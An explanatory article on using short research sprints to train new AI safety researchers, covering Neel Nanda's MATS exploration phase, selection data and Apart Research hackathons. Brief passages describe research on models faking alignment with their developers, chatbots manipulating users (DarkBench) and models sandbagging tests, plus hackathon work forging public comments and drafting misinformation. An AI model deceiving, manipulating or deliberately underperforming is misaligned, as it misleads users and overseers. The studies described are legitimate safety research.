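# Short research sprints as training for new AI safety researchers

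## What is a research sprint, and what is the time limit for?

A research sprint is a research project with a deadline set in advance, between two days and two weeks away, that produces a written result. In AI safety, the field that tries to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm, training programmes set sprints for newcomers, some of whom have never run their own experiment. The deadline is meant to make participants produce a write-up even if the work goes badly, give them practice at working fast, and let both them and the programme find out whether they are suited to research.

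Two organisations, MATS and Apart Research, have documented their sprints in some detail. MATS is an educational nonprofit that pairs new researchers with experienced mentors. Its main fellowship is full time and lasts 10 to 12 weeks, after which fellows can apply for a funded extension of 6 to 12 months, according to its *Autumn 2026* page. Each mentor or team of mentors leads a group called a stream. Neel Nanda, who runs the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, starts his stream with five weeks online, the last two of which are a sprint. Apart Research also uses the word "sprint" for its hackathons, weekend events at which teams start and finish a project in about 48 hours.

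Much of the advice on sprints comes from mechanistic interpretability, the study of how AI models work by examining their weights (the numbers a model learns in training) and activations (the numbers it computes as it runs). Many experiments in this field take minutes and need little computing power. Nanda hopes his account holds for other empirical sciences with quick experiments, but warns that it reflects his own experience and may not generalise.

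One purpose of a sprint is to produce output. Nanda observes that researchers often leave writing to the last minute, and that many did not really understand their project until they wrote it up. In *Neel Nanda MATS Applications Open (Due Aug 29)* (2025), he asked applicants to spend about 12 hours, and at most 20, on a problem of their choice, with up to two more hours for a summary. He also encouraged people who were unsure about the field to apply, because they would learn from the task whether it suited them. Apart Research similarly lets working scientists and engineers try safety research over a weekend without leaving their jobs.

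Speed needs a definition because a team can hurry without learning anything. *Velocity in Research*, Liu and Gillespie's slides for a Stanford course, distinguishes progress (how far a project has moved) from velocity (how much the researcher has learned in the time). Liu and Gillespie would consider a week in which ten ideas fail for ten different reasons a good one, with low progress but high velocity.

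### Skills sorted by how soon feedback comes

Nanda's case for short projects starts from the four stages of research he describes in *How I Think About My Research Process* (2025). In ideation, the researcher chooses a problem. In exploration, they do not yet know the right question and run many quick experiments to gain information. Understanding begins once they have a specific hypothesis and can look for evidence for and against it. In distillation, they reduce the findings to a few claims, collect enough evidence to persuade a sceptic, and write the work up. He thinks beginners tend to get stuck early because they believe they are testing a hypothesis when they are still exploring. They expect an obvious next step and feel bad when they have none.

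These stages call on different skills, which Nanda sorts by how long a person waits to find out whether they did the thing well.

| Wait for feedback | Skills |
|---|---|
| Minutes to hours | Writing, running and debugging experiments; interpreting a single result |
| Days | Exploring without getting stuck; grasping the field's concepts; writing up results |
| Weeks | Choosing the next experiment; deciding when to pivot (drop a project or approach and start another); recognising a bad idea without first doing the project |
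| Months | Having good research ideas |

Having good ideas is the core of research taste, the judgment researchers build through experience about which problems and experiments are worth pursuing. Chris Olah, a pioneer of mechanistic interpretability, points out in *Research Taste Exercises* that testing an idea often takes months, so a researcher gets feedback on their taste only a few times a year. In the third post of *My Research Process*, Nanda compares taste to a neural network that needs a lot of varied training data but gets very little.

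A researcher who debugs experiments for a week gets dozens of corrections, but may not learn until the next year whether the topic was a good choice. Nanda therefore tells beginners to start by practising the skills that get fast feedback, on projects small enough to abandon. For the slower skills, he tells them to rely on other people's judgement at first, by extending a published paper or taking a problem from a mentor.

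Short projects also give practice at pivoting. A learner who fills twelve weeks with two-week sprints has to decide five times whether to carry on, while someone on a single twelve-week project may never have to. But the learner won't get a clear lesson from every decision, because people who drop a project seldom learn whether it would have worked.

### From the basics to two-week sprints

Nanda lays out three steps for learners. The first takes at most a month and covers the basics: coding a transformer (the kind of network behind language models) from scratch, linear algebra, the main interpretability techniques and a rough overview of the field. He tells people to move on after the month even though they will not feel ready.

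The learner then spends two to four weeks on mini-projects, which are throwaway projects of one to five days each. These are for practice, not publication. The learner concentrates on exploring and testing hypotheses, without yet worrying about having good ideas or producing good write-ups.

After that, the learner works in sprints of one to two weeks, now also paying attention to choosing the problem and writing up what went well. Each sprint ends with a post-mortem, a one- to two-hour review of what they tried, what failed and what they would do differently. They then pivot to something else unless the project is going very well, in which case they do another sprint on it. A longer project can grow out of several sprints. The default to pivot matters because most people carry on with a project until they find a reason to stop, whereas Nanda asks them for a reason to continue.

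He also gives stopping rules for exploration within a project. In the mini-project step, two hours without learning anything is the signal to try another approach, and after two or three dead ends it is fine to pick another problem. In the sprint step, a researcher who has learned nothing new should probably change approach after five hours and seriously consider changing project after two days. Under all of these rules, an experiment that fails in an informative way does not count against the project. Nanda also warns, in the second post of *My Research Process*, that people who switch all the time without exploring anything properly learn nothing.

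Professional researchers also use time limits. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Google DeepMind's interpretability team recommends setting the length of an exploration in advance, checking in when the time is up, ideally with someone outside the project, and extending at most once. The team aims to know within two weeks whether a direction is working. It argues that without a limit, researchers can lose many months to an unproductive direction. Nanda runs this team, so its practice shows his advice in use but adds little independent support for it.

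### Cheapest test first

In *Research as a Stochastic Decision Process*, the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt gives a more formal reason for failing early. His rule is to reduce uncertainty as fast as possible. He reports that he made little progress for over a year before adopting this approach, and then finished a project every four months on average, though he credits other changes too.

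Suppose a project has two parts and both must succeed. One is a long calculation of a familiar kind, which takes 12 hours and works 90% of the time. The other is new to the researcher, takes 2 hours and works 65% of the time. Starting with the calculation saves 10% of 2 hours on average, or 12 minutes, because a failure there makes the other part unnecessary. Starting with the unfamiliar part saves 35% of 12 hours, a little over 4 hours. For projects with many parts Steinhardt ranks each by its failure rate,

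λ = ln(1/p) / T,

where p is the chance of success and T the time the part takes, and does the part with the highest rate first. Here the rates are about 0.009 per hour for the calculation and 0.215 for the unfamiliar part. The formula assumes that a doomed part is equally likely to reveal itself at any moment, which is only roughly true, and nobody knows the probabilities with much precision. Better still, in his view, is to look for a cheap sign of whether each part can work before carrying out any of them, for instance by reading a few examples from a dataset before downloading and cleaning the whole of it.

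In *Tips for Empirical Alignment Research*, Ethan Perez, who supervises safety research on language models, bases his working method on this rule. He advises researchers with a new idea to begin by sending 10 to 100 messages to a chatbot. If that is not enough, they add worked examples to the prompt, then sample many answers and keep the best. They train the model further only after that, and they leave reinforcement learning, the slowest and most complicated option, until last. Perez thinks this kind of care can yield ten or more times as much information per unit of time. Early in a project he wants prototypes that take a day or less, and later he wants experiments that finish overnight. He considers it fine, even good, to switch projects once returns diminish. When he judges collaborators, he gives 45% of the weight to how quickly they implement ideas and run experiments, and he thinks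 most people can do well on his criteria after 6 to 18 months of practice.

Steinhardt's rule orders the parts of one project. A programme of sprints extends it to whole projects, but his essay also contains an objection to doing so. He argues that a failed experiment is weak evidence by itself against an idea, because the researcher has tried perhaps a thousandth of the ways to carry it out. To rule an idea out, he wants a solid argument for why the approach cannot work, and losing enthusiasm after a few attempts is not enough.

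Liu and Gillespie go further and call quick pivots dangerous. They say nearly every project has a "swamp", a long stretch in which nothing works. People typically give up after a week in it, convinced that the project has a fatal flaw, and then find that the next project has a swamp too. Liu and Gillespie recommend staying with the project but asking a narrower question, and faking or leaving out everything that doesn't affect the answer. For example, one team that wanted to feed video frames to a model was still downloading videos after two weeks. It could have tested the modified model immediately on blank images.

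Part of this disagreement comes from differences in aims and hours. Students on the Stanford course work about ten hours a week, so a week stuck in the swamp is less working time than the two full days Nanda allows. Abandoning a project that might have succeeded can also do much more harm to someone who needs a finished result than to someone who is practising.

### An invented example

The numbers in this example are made up. A learner has 12 weeks, and each idea they could pursue has a 20% chance of being good, meaning that eight weeks of work would turn it into a solid result. If they commit to one idea at the start, they have a 20% chance of success.

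Suppose they instead test four ideas for a week each and spend the remaining eight weeks on one that looks good. If a week's test is always right, they fail only when all four ideas are bad, which happens 41% of the time (0.8⁴), so they succeed 59% of the time.

No real test is that reliable. If the test passes 70% of good ideas and 20% of bad ones, then 30% of all ideas pass, and 46.7% of those are good. At least one of the four ideas passes 76% of the time. When none does, the learner picks one of the four anyway, and that idea is good 8.6% of the time. The overall chance of success is 0.760 × 0.467 + 0.240 × 0.086, or about 37.5%. If a week of work on each idea reveals nothing, the chance falls back to 20%, and the learner has used four weeks.

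So the case for sprints depends heavily on how much a learner can find out in a week. It also depends on whether eight weeks is enough to finish a good idea. If some good ideas need all twelve weeks, the imperfect test is still worthwhile as long as the learner can finish a little over half of the good ones in eight.

A one-week test tends to reject good ideas that take longer to show promise. Suppose half of the good ideas show promise quickly and pass 70% of the time, while the other half are slow and pass only 20% of the time, the same rate as bad ideas. The learner then discards four in five of the slow good ideas, and among the good ideas that pass, quick ones outnumber slow ones by 3.5 to 1. Working harder during the week does not help, because at that point a slow good idea looks the same as a bad one. A field that chose all its projects by such tests would drift towards questions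 that can be answered early.

In August 2026, MATS opened applications for a separate residency of 6 to 24 months, saying that foundational problems in AI safety often take years of sustained effort. The residency is for experienced researchers, not beginners.

A newcomer can still take on a slow problem with help from someone whose judgment is better than a week's test. Google DeepMind describes a MATS project, led by Christina Lu under Jack Lindsey of Anthropic, in which the team tried things for a month or two without a clear goal before finding a pattern in a model's activations that seemed to correspond to its character as an assistant. A strict two-week limit might have ended the project. The DeepMind team attributes the success of Lindsey's group to great research taste and early access to new models, and expects many readers to have neither. A mentor can provide both. In the invented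 example, a mentor whose suggestions proved good 40% of the time would help the learner more than four weeks of imperfect testing, and would leave all twelve weeks for the work. The Anthropic stream at MATS combines mentors' judgment with short tests. Mentors pitch projects at the start, and fellows have about a week to try them before stating their preferences.

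## How does Neel Nanda's MATS training phase work, and whom does it select?

Nanda's five online weeks, which MATS used to call the training phase and now calls the exploration phase, end with a sprint. He uses the sprint both to teach participants and to select them, and he decides only afterwards who joins him for the main fellowship.

### The autumn 2025 round

Applicants had until 29 August 2025 to send Nanda their 12-hour research task on a problem in mechanistic interpretability. General study beforehand did not count towards the time limit, so a newcomer could spend weeks on tutorials first. Nanda provided a long list of problems to choose from, along with successful write-ups from earlier rounds. He also accepted applicants' earlier research, but held it to a higher standard.

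Ideally, Nanda learns something new from an application. The applicant picks a hypothesis about a model, gathers evidence for and against it, and explains both clearly. He looks for technical skill, clear writing, sensible choices about what to investigate, and scepticism. He advises people to try the obvious method first. He warns that applicants can easily waste effort on sparse autoencoders (extra networks that split a model's activations into features, some of which match recognisable concepts) when something simpler would work as well or better. He prefers topics close to his own interests, which have moved from reverse-engineering whole models towards studying their high-level behaviour and using interpretability in practice. Strong work on another topic can still succeed.

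Nanda strongly recommends that applicants use language models for the task, because he wants to know how well they will do as researchers, and researchers would have these tools. Applicants remain responsible for the quality of their code and prose, and he rejects documents that read like careless AI output. MATS generally, by contrast, forbids applicants to use a language model to write any part of an application unless a particular form or test allows it, and may disqualify those who break this rule.

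Nanda planned to admit about 32 people to the exploration phase, which ran from 29 September to 31 October and paid a stipend. For the first three weeks, candidates worked part time and chose how to prepare. They could read papers, attend talks, fill gaps in their knowledge, or try mini-projects lasting several days with other candidates. For the last two weeks, they worked full time in pairs on a research sprint.

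Nanda then filled about eight places in the research phase, choosing fellows largely on their work in the sprint. This phase ran for 12 weeks in Berkeley. Fellows again worked in pairs, this time on a paper, and each pair met him for an hour and a half a week. He sees his main job in this phase as using his research taste to help them, for example in choosing a problem, designing a clean experiment or recognising a dead end.

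The next round kept the same format. Ha (2025), a MATS staff member, announced it in *Neel Nanda's MATS Summer 2026 Applications Open!*, with the dates in the right-hand column.

| Step | Winter 2026 fellowship | Summer 2026 fellowship |
|---|---|---|
| Applications due | 29 August 2025 | 23 December 2025 |
| First decisions | 16 September | About 12 January |
| Exploration phase | 29 September to 31 October | 2 February to 6 March |
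| Second decisions | 6 November | Mid-March |
| Research phase | 5 January to 27 March 2026 | 1 June to 21 August 2026 |

It is unclear whether the format has changed since. For the winter 2027 fellowship, MATS set a single deadline of 6 September 2026 and did not mention a separate exploration phase. Nanda's rounds have previously run on their own timetable, so this does not mean that he has stopped. MATS's *Neel Nanda* page still describes him as keen to take more fellows but gives no dates.

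### What a mini-project looks like

A document that appears to be the mini-project sign-up list for an earlier round, in spring 2025, starts with coding tutorials and goes on to open-ended problems, some of which the candidates proposed. It has no named author, but people on it refer to their applications and credit one idea to Nanda.

One task is to work out how Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, adds numbers. Given "105+321=", the model should continue with "426", and the candidate looks for the parts of the network that produce this answer. A common technique is activation patching, in which the researcher runs the model on two different sums, copies one component's activations from the first run into the second, and checks whether the answer changes. If it moves towards the answer to the first sum, that component probably carries information about the numbers. If the answer doesn't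 change, the researcher tries another component.

Another task uses a sparse autoencoder to change how the same model writes. The candidate finds a feature that seems to represent a simple concept such as anger, strengthens it while the model is producing text, and checks whether the text becomes angrier. The candidate can get a first result in a day or so, and then learn how easy it is to misread. A feature that is active on angry text may really respond to swearing, and strengthening it too much can turn the output into nonsense.

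A more ambitious proposal was a one-day trial sprint on detecting deception. The candidate would first follow a published method for making a large model pretend to share its developers' aims. They would then train a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's activations, to detect when the model was pretending. Finally, they would test the probe in situations unlike those used in training, because a probe that works only on the original examples may have learned to detect their wording rather than deception.

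Projects like these are well suited to practising skills that give quick feedback, which Nanda wants beginners to practise first. They also let candidates work with several possible partners before the sprint.

### The winter 2023-24 round, and who gets in

*MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective*, by Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues, describes an earlier version of the training phase with more of a syllabus. For three weeks, Nanda lectured, did research in front of the group, and brainstormed open problems. The trainees read papers together, programmed in pairs, and discussed questions such as whether mechanistic interpretability is useful at all. Then they did a two-week sprint in pairs, as trainees do now.

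Nanda admitted 30 people that winter and 10 of them advanced, a slightly better chance than the one in four he planned for in autumn 2025. The pairs he accepted continued their sprint projects in the research phase, so the sprint also served as a trial of the project. A stipend of $4,800 went to 24 trainees, and 15 others took part without one because money was short. The total of 39 is higher than the 30 he admitted because some trainees chose to audit the phase with no possibility of advancing. Rocket and colleagues, who worked on the programme, take this as a sign that the training is worth having for its own sake, and it does at least show that some people wanted the training without a chance at the research phase.

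The people who reach the research phase have varied backgrounds. Nanda lists 33 from the four cohorts before the autumn 2025 round. Nine were doing a PhD in machine learning or had recently finished one, seven were undergraduates, and there were also five former software engineers, two quantitative traders and a neuroscientist. Five of the eight people in the summer 2025 cohort, MATS 8.0, had little prior experience in mechanistic interpretability, though in other years he has taken people who had already written several good papers in the field. This mix fits his aim of choosing people for their promise rather than their credentials, but it doesn't show that he chose the right ones, since nobody knows how the people he turned down would have done.

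### How other MATS streams choose and train

In winter 2023-24 the other streams had no training phase. Rocket and colleagues explain that MATS replaced its usual preparatory course with seven weekly discussions of AI safety strategy, held during the research phase. The median fellow went to four of them, and just over half would have preferred fewer. Halfway through the research phase, every fellow had to submit a research plan setting out the risk they wanted to reduce, how their work might reduce it, and what they would do next. Former fellows graded the plans, and MATS sometimes used the grades to help decide who could stay for the extension.

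The sprint shows Nanda whether applicants can get a project moving, not just justify one in a research plan, before he commits to twelve weeks of supervision. Mentors in the other streams had to decide earlier, based on written questions, tasks and, for some applicants, a coding test. Applying to those streams could take as long as Nanda's task. One person who applied to many mentors for summer 2024 logged 31 hours, including 11 interviews, and found that research ideas were the most common subject.

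Selection has since become more centralised. For winter 2027, MATS asked all applicants to submit written answers and take a 20-minute reasoning test. Applicants for empirical research who passed this stage took one or two standard assessments of research taste and technical skill, with a coding assessment of three to five hours. They then applied to individual streams, whose mentors could add interviews and work tests before ranking the candidates. A matching process used rankings from both mentors and candidates to decide the offers.

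Some mentors also start with short trials, but they hold them after admission, to choose a project. Fellows in the Anthropic stream, for example, already have a place when they do their week of testing. In early 2026, members of the stream led by Alex Turner of Google DeepMind and Alex Cloud of Anthropic spent about five of the twelve weeks on small experiments, looking for a project they were excited about, according to a fellow's account, *MATS 9 Retrospective and Advice*. The same fellow thought most teams settled on a project within two weeks. Nobody's place depended on these trials, so fellows could drop a weak idea without worrying about how it looked. In Nanda's sprint, a pair that drops its idea on the eighth day has less than a week left to impress him.

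Arthur Conmy, a mentor and Anthropic research engineer who was once a fellow in Nanda's stream, plans to interview sprint participants whom Nanda cannot take, according to MATS's *Arthur Conmy* page. He values speed highly and finds it easier to steer a fellow's project than to teach someone to work fast from scratch. A sprint gives him some evidence of how fast a participant works.

### Does a sprint reveal who is suited to research?

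The two-week sprint may be a good test of research ability, because a mentor can see which experiments a pair chose, how they handled a disappointing result, and whether their conclusions follow from their evidence. An interview or a coding test shows much less of this. But the outcome of a sprint also depends a lot on luck, since a capable pair may pick a problem that yields nothing interesting. A mentor reading a joint write-up also cannot easily tell who had the ideas. And the sprint may favour fast workers over slower people who would do better on a year-long project.

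The available figures concern other parts of the application. An unsigned analysis of data from MATS (2026), dated 10 May, covers five cohorts and looks for anything in an application that predicts how a fellow will do. One part of it, MATS's *C2 — What application features predict mentor-eval scores?*, compares applications with the ratings that mentors later gave. The features included education and coding-test scores and, in the two later cohorts, reviewers' scores for qualities such as research independence. Together they explained 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in mentors' ratings, in cohorts of 57, 67 and 55 fellows. (The page's own summary puts the share below 25%, which does not match its table.)

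Even these shares are probably too high, because a statistical model with many inputs and few people will always fit some noise. The models for the two later cohorts seem to have had about nine inputs each. Nine columns of random numbers would, on average, explain about 14% of the variation among 67 people and 17% among 55.

The coding test was an especially poor predictor of fellows' performance. In three cohorts, MATS found that a high score made admission more likely but had almost no relation to mentors' later ratings. The analysis recommends giving the test less weight or dropping it. That may go too far, because mentors rate only the people who got in, and those people tended to score well. In winter 2023-24, 40% of accepted fellows had a perfect score, compared with 15% of applicants. When fellows' scores are all high, they can't predict who will get better ratings, even if the test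 helped screen out weaker applicants. The same problem would affect any study of Nanda's sprint that looked only at the people he chose.

MATS has also tried to test research taste directly by asking applicants to evaluate an imaginary line of research. MATS's *A5 — Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?* covers 393 people who took this test for summer 2026. At least one stream ranked 47% of those in the top grade, compared with 12% of those in the bottom grade. Overall, the relation was weak. In a random pair of one ranked and one unranked applicant, the ranked one had the higher score about 63% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Mentors' rankings are also only judgments about who will do well. Another weakness of the test was that 24 people whom MATS marked as having cheated with AI tools scored, on average, almost exactly as high as the top grade. Nanda avoids this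 problem by allowing AI tools and judging the resulting research.

One result appears to support the sprint. MATS's *A4 — Did the special-advance pathways add value?* traces 23 of Nanda's trainees in the summer 2026 applicant pool. At least one stream ranked 13 of them (57%), compared with 19% of all empirical applicants who reached the final stage. Fourteen of the 23 had failed the central scoring, but streams still ranked eight of those 14. No stream ranked any of the 892 other applicants who failed it and had no special route forward.

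This could mean that Nanda finds good people whom the central scoring misses. But the page acknowledges that the stream that ranked them may have been his own. He planned to take about eight people, so his choices alone could account for most of the 13. In that case, Nanda was ranking people he had already picked, so the figure isn't an independent check on his judgment.

None of this measures how well the sprint predicts later work. To measure that, Nanda would have to record a score for every sprint and compare it with later ratings from mentors who had not seen the scores. Participants who go on to other streams would be the most useful cases because they include people he turned down, but there are few of them, and their new mentors also selected them.

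### The cost to those who are not chosen

About three in four people who enter the exploration phase do not get a place in the research phase. Nanda says some find the competition very stressful, even though participants are generally friendly and need one another as partners. He also provides little structure, because he has more than 30 participants to himself, and he says this works poorly for some people. Most events fall between 5 and 8 pm UK time, which is the middle of the night in much of Asia. People with full-time jobs may struggle to find the time. Nanda describes his assessments of applicants' potential as very noisy, so some participants will miss out by bad luck.

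The timing of the second decision adds to the burden on candidates. In the autumn 2025 round, Nanda planned to announce it on 6 November, but MATS's *Frequently Asked Questions* page gives 2 October as the final deadline for that winter's programme, so anyone who wanted another stream as a fallback had to apply by the fourth day of the exploration phase. In the following round, candidates learned in mid-March whether they had a place for the summer, when many internships have already filled. A student who turned down another offer to do the sprint could then fail to get a MATS place as well.

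Those Nanda turns down keep the stipend for the five weeks, which MATS lists as $4,200 in one answer on that page and $4,800 in another, and they can apply again. In MATS 8.0, five people who went no further than the exploration phase found other mentors in the same cohort through it, and Nanda helped several more turn their sprints into papers. If that round was about the size of the next one, the five were roughly a fifth of those he turned down. Conmy's interviews may raise that share. For everyone else, the value of taking part depends on what they learned, so candidates with a good alternative for the same months risk more.

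## What happens at an Apart Research hackathon, and afterwards?

Apart Research asks much less of newcomers than Nanda does. It runs a hackathon about once a month, usually open to anyone who signs up, and people take part online or at a local site. Each team has a weekend instead of two weeks to produce a report, and Apart then uses the reports to decide whom to support for longer.

### From Friday to Sunday

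Apart Research scheduled a hackathon for 30 January to 1 February 2026 on technical AI governance, meaning tools for checking that AI developers keep to rules and agreements. Online talks began on the Wednesday before. The Berkeley site opened at 5 pm on Friday, with a talk at 6 pm, and was open from 10 am to 8 pm on Saturday and Sunday. Participants chose among five tracks, including hardware verification, and each team could use $400 in computing credits.

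People who arrive without a team look for one on the first evening. Mentors answer questions in person or on Discord. Apart supplies starter code and project ideas, and lets people join partway through, according to Apart Research's *Apart Sprints* page.

By the end of the weekend, each team submits a short report, with code and data if it has them. *The AI × Biosecurity Research Hackathon* (Hoelscher-Obermaier, Raldúa Veuthey et al., 2026) describes the plans for an event in April 2026. The organisers planned for more than 40 judges to score submissions on novelty, impact, rigour and clarity, and offered $6,000 in prizes. Because some of this work could also help someone cause an outbreak, they planned to review every submission before publishing it and to hold back code or data that would make misuse easier. They also rejected proposed tracks that would have tested biosafety measures directly.

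For many participants, the introductions may be worth more than the modest prize money. The Berkeley event offered $2,000 in prizes and a fast track to job interviews at Lucid Computing, one of the partners, and to fellowships at Apart and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

Many people sign up and never submit anything. For a three-day sprint on AI and democracy in 2024, 153 people signed up, and about 60 of them produced 23 entries.

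That sprint also shows how much a team can do on a policy question in a weekend. One winning team studied the public comments that US federal agencies collect. It used AI to write large numbers of realistic comments, and also forged comments in the style of influential organisations. It asked 38 people to judge which comments were genuine, and they were often unsure. Another winner built a tool that finds misinformation in a text and drafts two replies, one to counter it and one to spread it.

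Each project showed that a kind of abuse is possible, which is about as much as a team can do in a weekend. Neither team measured how much harm the abuse would do in practice. One judge wanted to know how the misinformation tool would affect real social media posts, which would take a much longer study. Another thought the team behind the comment experiment already had enough for a paper.

### Bogotá, June 2026

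The Global South AI Safety Hackathon, held from 19 to 21 June 2026, had 17 sites in Latin America, Africa and the Asia-Pacific region and drew 216 submissions. The fullest description of a single site is *Running the Bogotá hub of Apart's Global South AI Safety Hackathon*, by the site's main organiser, a political scientist who had never been to a hackathon and had six weeks to prepare. The organiser has a reason to present the weekend favourably, since the piece ends with a request for funding to do this work full time, but also describes much that went wrong.

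The Bogotá organiser received 179 applications for about 40 places and accepted around 60 people, expecting some to drop out. Besides filling in Apart's usual form, applicants had to name a problem they wanted to work on and say how they would start. Thirty-three people came on the Friday, and 25 of them submitted a total of 11 reports, each four to eight pages long.

Most were new to the field. Of the 13 who answered a survey beforehand, two had published work on AI safety, and nine had at most taken a course or read about it. Even so, six of their 11 reports ranked in the top fifth of all 216 submissions. Two were among the six overall winners, though Apart had reserved three of those places for Latin America. One winning team compiled an open dataset of attacks by armed groups in Colombia using modified commercial drones, and analysed the implications for regulation.

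The results in Mexico suggest that selecting applicants helped. AI Safety México ran sites in Mérida and Guadalajara, where 65 of the 106 registrants took part and submitted 19 projects. Most were students or early in their careers, and none had done AI safety research before. One project reached the top fifth. Bogotá also had mentors on site all weekend, so selection may explain only part of the difference.

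The Mexican organisers held a three-hour practice hackathon on the first day and found that many participants expected to build a product, a problem that more technical skill would not have solved. Mentors then had time to help them find a research question instead. Learning in a weekend how research differs from building a product is useful, even if the resulting report is poor.

The Bogotá site cost about $3,430, of which Apart paid about $3,030. Nearly half the total went on food, and $528 went on renting a large house for three nights. The total comes to $104 per attendee and about $310 per report. It excludes the prizes, judging and online platform, which Apart paid for centrally, and the organiser's unpaid time. If the organising took, say, 100 hours, paying $20 an hour would have raised the cost per report to about $490. The Mexican sites cost only about $35 per person, thanks to free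 venues and a volunteer team that worked on the event for three months. The Bogotá organiser considers time, rather than money or talent, the main limit on running more events.

Several of the problems in Bogotá affected the research directly. It was hard to form teams because nobody had published a list of participants and their interests, and one strong participant left partly for that reason. The internet connection was unreliable and the site had no computing credits, so participants used their own mobile data and paid for their own computing. The best technical mentors were available only online. The last day was also a national election day, so some people arrived late or left early. Even so, 12 people stayed until five in the morning to finish.

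Sixteen people at the site answered Apart's survey afterwards. Fourteen said they were trying to move into AI safety, and nine were continuing their project or starting related work. The organiser advises treating the figure of fourteen with caution. Half of those who came on Friday did not answer, and people who had left early were probably less likely to. Answers given soon after an exciting weekend are also weak evidence of what people will be doing a year later.

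### The Studio and the Fellowship

Teams with promising reports can go on to two further stages. Apart Research's *Fellowships* page gives the usual selection rates, and Apart's November 2025 fundraising post gives the costs.

| Stage | Length | Who continues to it | Apart's cost estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hackathon | About 48 hours | Usually anyone who signs up | $12,500 for an event with over 300 people |
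| Studio | 4 to 6 weeks | Teams behind the top 5–20% of projects | $1,000 per participant |
| Fellowship | 4 to 6 months | About 40% of Studio participants | $5,000 per participant |

If the 40% applies to projects as well as people, 2% to 8% of weekend projects reach the Fellowship, or 4 to 17 projects from an event with 216 submissions.

Teams invited to the Studio have about two weeks to turn their report into a polished blog post, which serves as their application. According to Apart Research's *Blogpost* instructions, they should explain their work more clearly, compare it with the most similar earlier research, collect more samples and estimate how uncertain their results are. Apart warns against trying to improve the method as well, because teams tend to take on more than they can finish. Teams can stop after publishing the post.

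Participants who continue spend about four weeks on a research proposal, which they may also use to apply for a grant. Apart Research's *Understanding Apart Lab Studio* explains that they direct the project themselves, fill in a short progress form each week and can book feedback sessions with Apart's staff. Those with the best proposals move on to the Fellowship, where they aim to publish a paper. When Apart turns down a proposal from someone reliable, it sometimes invites them to join another team.

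The Fellowship is fully remote and requires at least ten hours a week. By default it pays no stipend, though Apart provides computing and travel support. It suits people who want to keep their jobs (74% of participants are working professionals) much better than people who need an income from research.

Apart Research calls this design a wide entry and a narrow exit. A weekend costs little per person, and Apart can use the report to judge people by their work instead of their credentials. It can then spend most of its money on the few who seem most promising. Apart sees letting people go after a weekend or the Studio as part of the design, because they leave with experience and a piece of work to show others.

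The approach depends on how well judges can recognise promise in a 48-hour report, and a weekend gives slow-starting ideas even less time to show it than a one-week test. Teams also get less expert help than MATS fellows, because project managers provide most of the support. Apart can therefore take more teams without waiting for mentors, but a newcomer who has chosen a poor problem may not hear that from anyone with good research taste. Apart's partnered fellowships address this with expert-defined projects and direct mentoring. Some, such as the one announced in *Applications Open for the Secure Program Synthesis Fellowship*, take applications directly, so not every fellow needs to have come through a hackathon.

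### Counting the results

By November 2025, Apart Research had counted more than 5,000 participants in 45 hackathons, 485 reports and 30 job placements. It had supported 45 people in the Studio since December 2024, and 105 fellows had produced 22 peer-reviewed publications. In January 2026 it reported more than 6,000 participants and 55 events, still with 22 papers. The Global South event and a January hackathon on AI manipulation have since added 286 reports between them.

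The 22 papers equal 4.5% of the 485 weekend reports, but that percentage is not a reliable estimate of how many reports become papers. Apart credits the papers to its fellows, some of whom may have joined the fellowship another way, and it does not say which papers grew out of which reports. Many of the reports were also too recent to have led to a paper.

The numbers may not cover the same period either. Apart has also given the figure of 485 alongside older, smaller totals. It had already reported the 105 fellows and 22 papers in a funding appeal from the first half of 2025, when it counted 42 hackathons and 3,500 participants. In November it gave the same paper count, although it reported in the same post that the NeurIPS machine-learning conference had accepted another Apart paper since June.

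The total of 5,000 participants may include many people who signed up or attended without submitting anything. It works out at about ten people for each of the 485 reports, but teams in Bogotá, in Mexico and at the democracy sprint averaged between two and three and a half people. At that size, the reports would account for at most about 1,700 participants. Alternatively, the count of reports may be out of date.

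Cost estimates vary just as much with what Apart includes. In the 2025 appeal, it told donors that $100,000 would pay for four peer-reviewed papers, or $25,000 each. Its other figures imply a similar cost, since spending $5,000 on each of 105 fellows to produce 22 papers comes to about $24,000 per paper. But Apart asked for $954,800 to run the whole organisation for a year and aimed, among other goals, to publish 10 to 15 papers. If papers were the only product, each would cost between $64,000 and $95,000. A donor who also values the training and events would count some of that money towards them.

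### From a weekend to a paper or a job

Some projects can be traced from the hackathon weekend to later work. At an Apart hackathon on mechanistic interpretability, a team asked how GPT-2, an early language model that writes one word at a time, chooses between "a" and "an". *We Discovered An Neuron*, the original entry by clementneo, used activation patching to trace the choice of "an" largely to a single neuron, one of the small units that make up the network. The entry won, and Miller and Neo extended it in *We Found An Neuron in GPT-2* (2023).

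They gave the model a sentence about picking fruit from an apple tree, then changed "apple" to "lemon" so that the model preferred "a". Restoring that one neuron's original activation recovered half of the lost preference for "an". In the longer version, they also checked the neuron on about 10 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of varied text and searched for other neurons tied to particular words. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) built on the result to study how different parts of a model work together. The project suited a weekend because the question was narrow and the experiments were quick.

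*DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), Apart's best-known project, also began at its hackathons. The team wrote 660 prompts designed to provoke chatbots into manipulating their users, for example by favouring their developer's products or changing the meaning of a text they have been asked to summarise. They tested 14 models and found such behaviour in 48% of conversations. The ICLR machine-learning conference selected the paper for an oral presentation. But its first author, Esben Kran, co-founded Apart and used to run it, so the paper is better evidence that a weekend can start a good project than that hackathons turn newcomers into researchers.

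Sami Jawhar, who also co-wrote the paper, is one of Apart's main career stories. In March 2024 Apart ran a hackathon with METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do on their own. Participants could earn bounties by writing test tasks, according to *Join the AI Evaluation Tasks Bounty Hackathon*. METR later hired Jawhar, and Apart says this was largely because of his hackathon project. Such an event resembles a work trial, since participants do the kind of work the employer needs. Jawhar appears to be the participant Apart elsewhere describes as a serial entrepreneur with a background in physics and robotics, so he may have had good prospects without the event.

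Cameron Tice also started with a weekend project, on catching models that deliberately do badly in tests. It won its hackathon and grew into a paper, *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models* (Tice, Kreer and colleagues, 2024). Tice later founded a research organisation, and a co-author, Prithviraj Singh Shahani, got a position at Anthropic, helped by his work at Apart.

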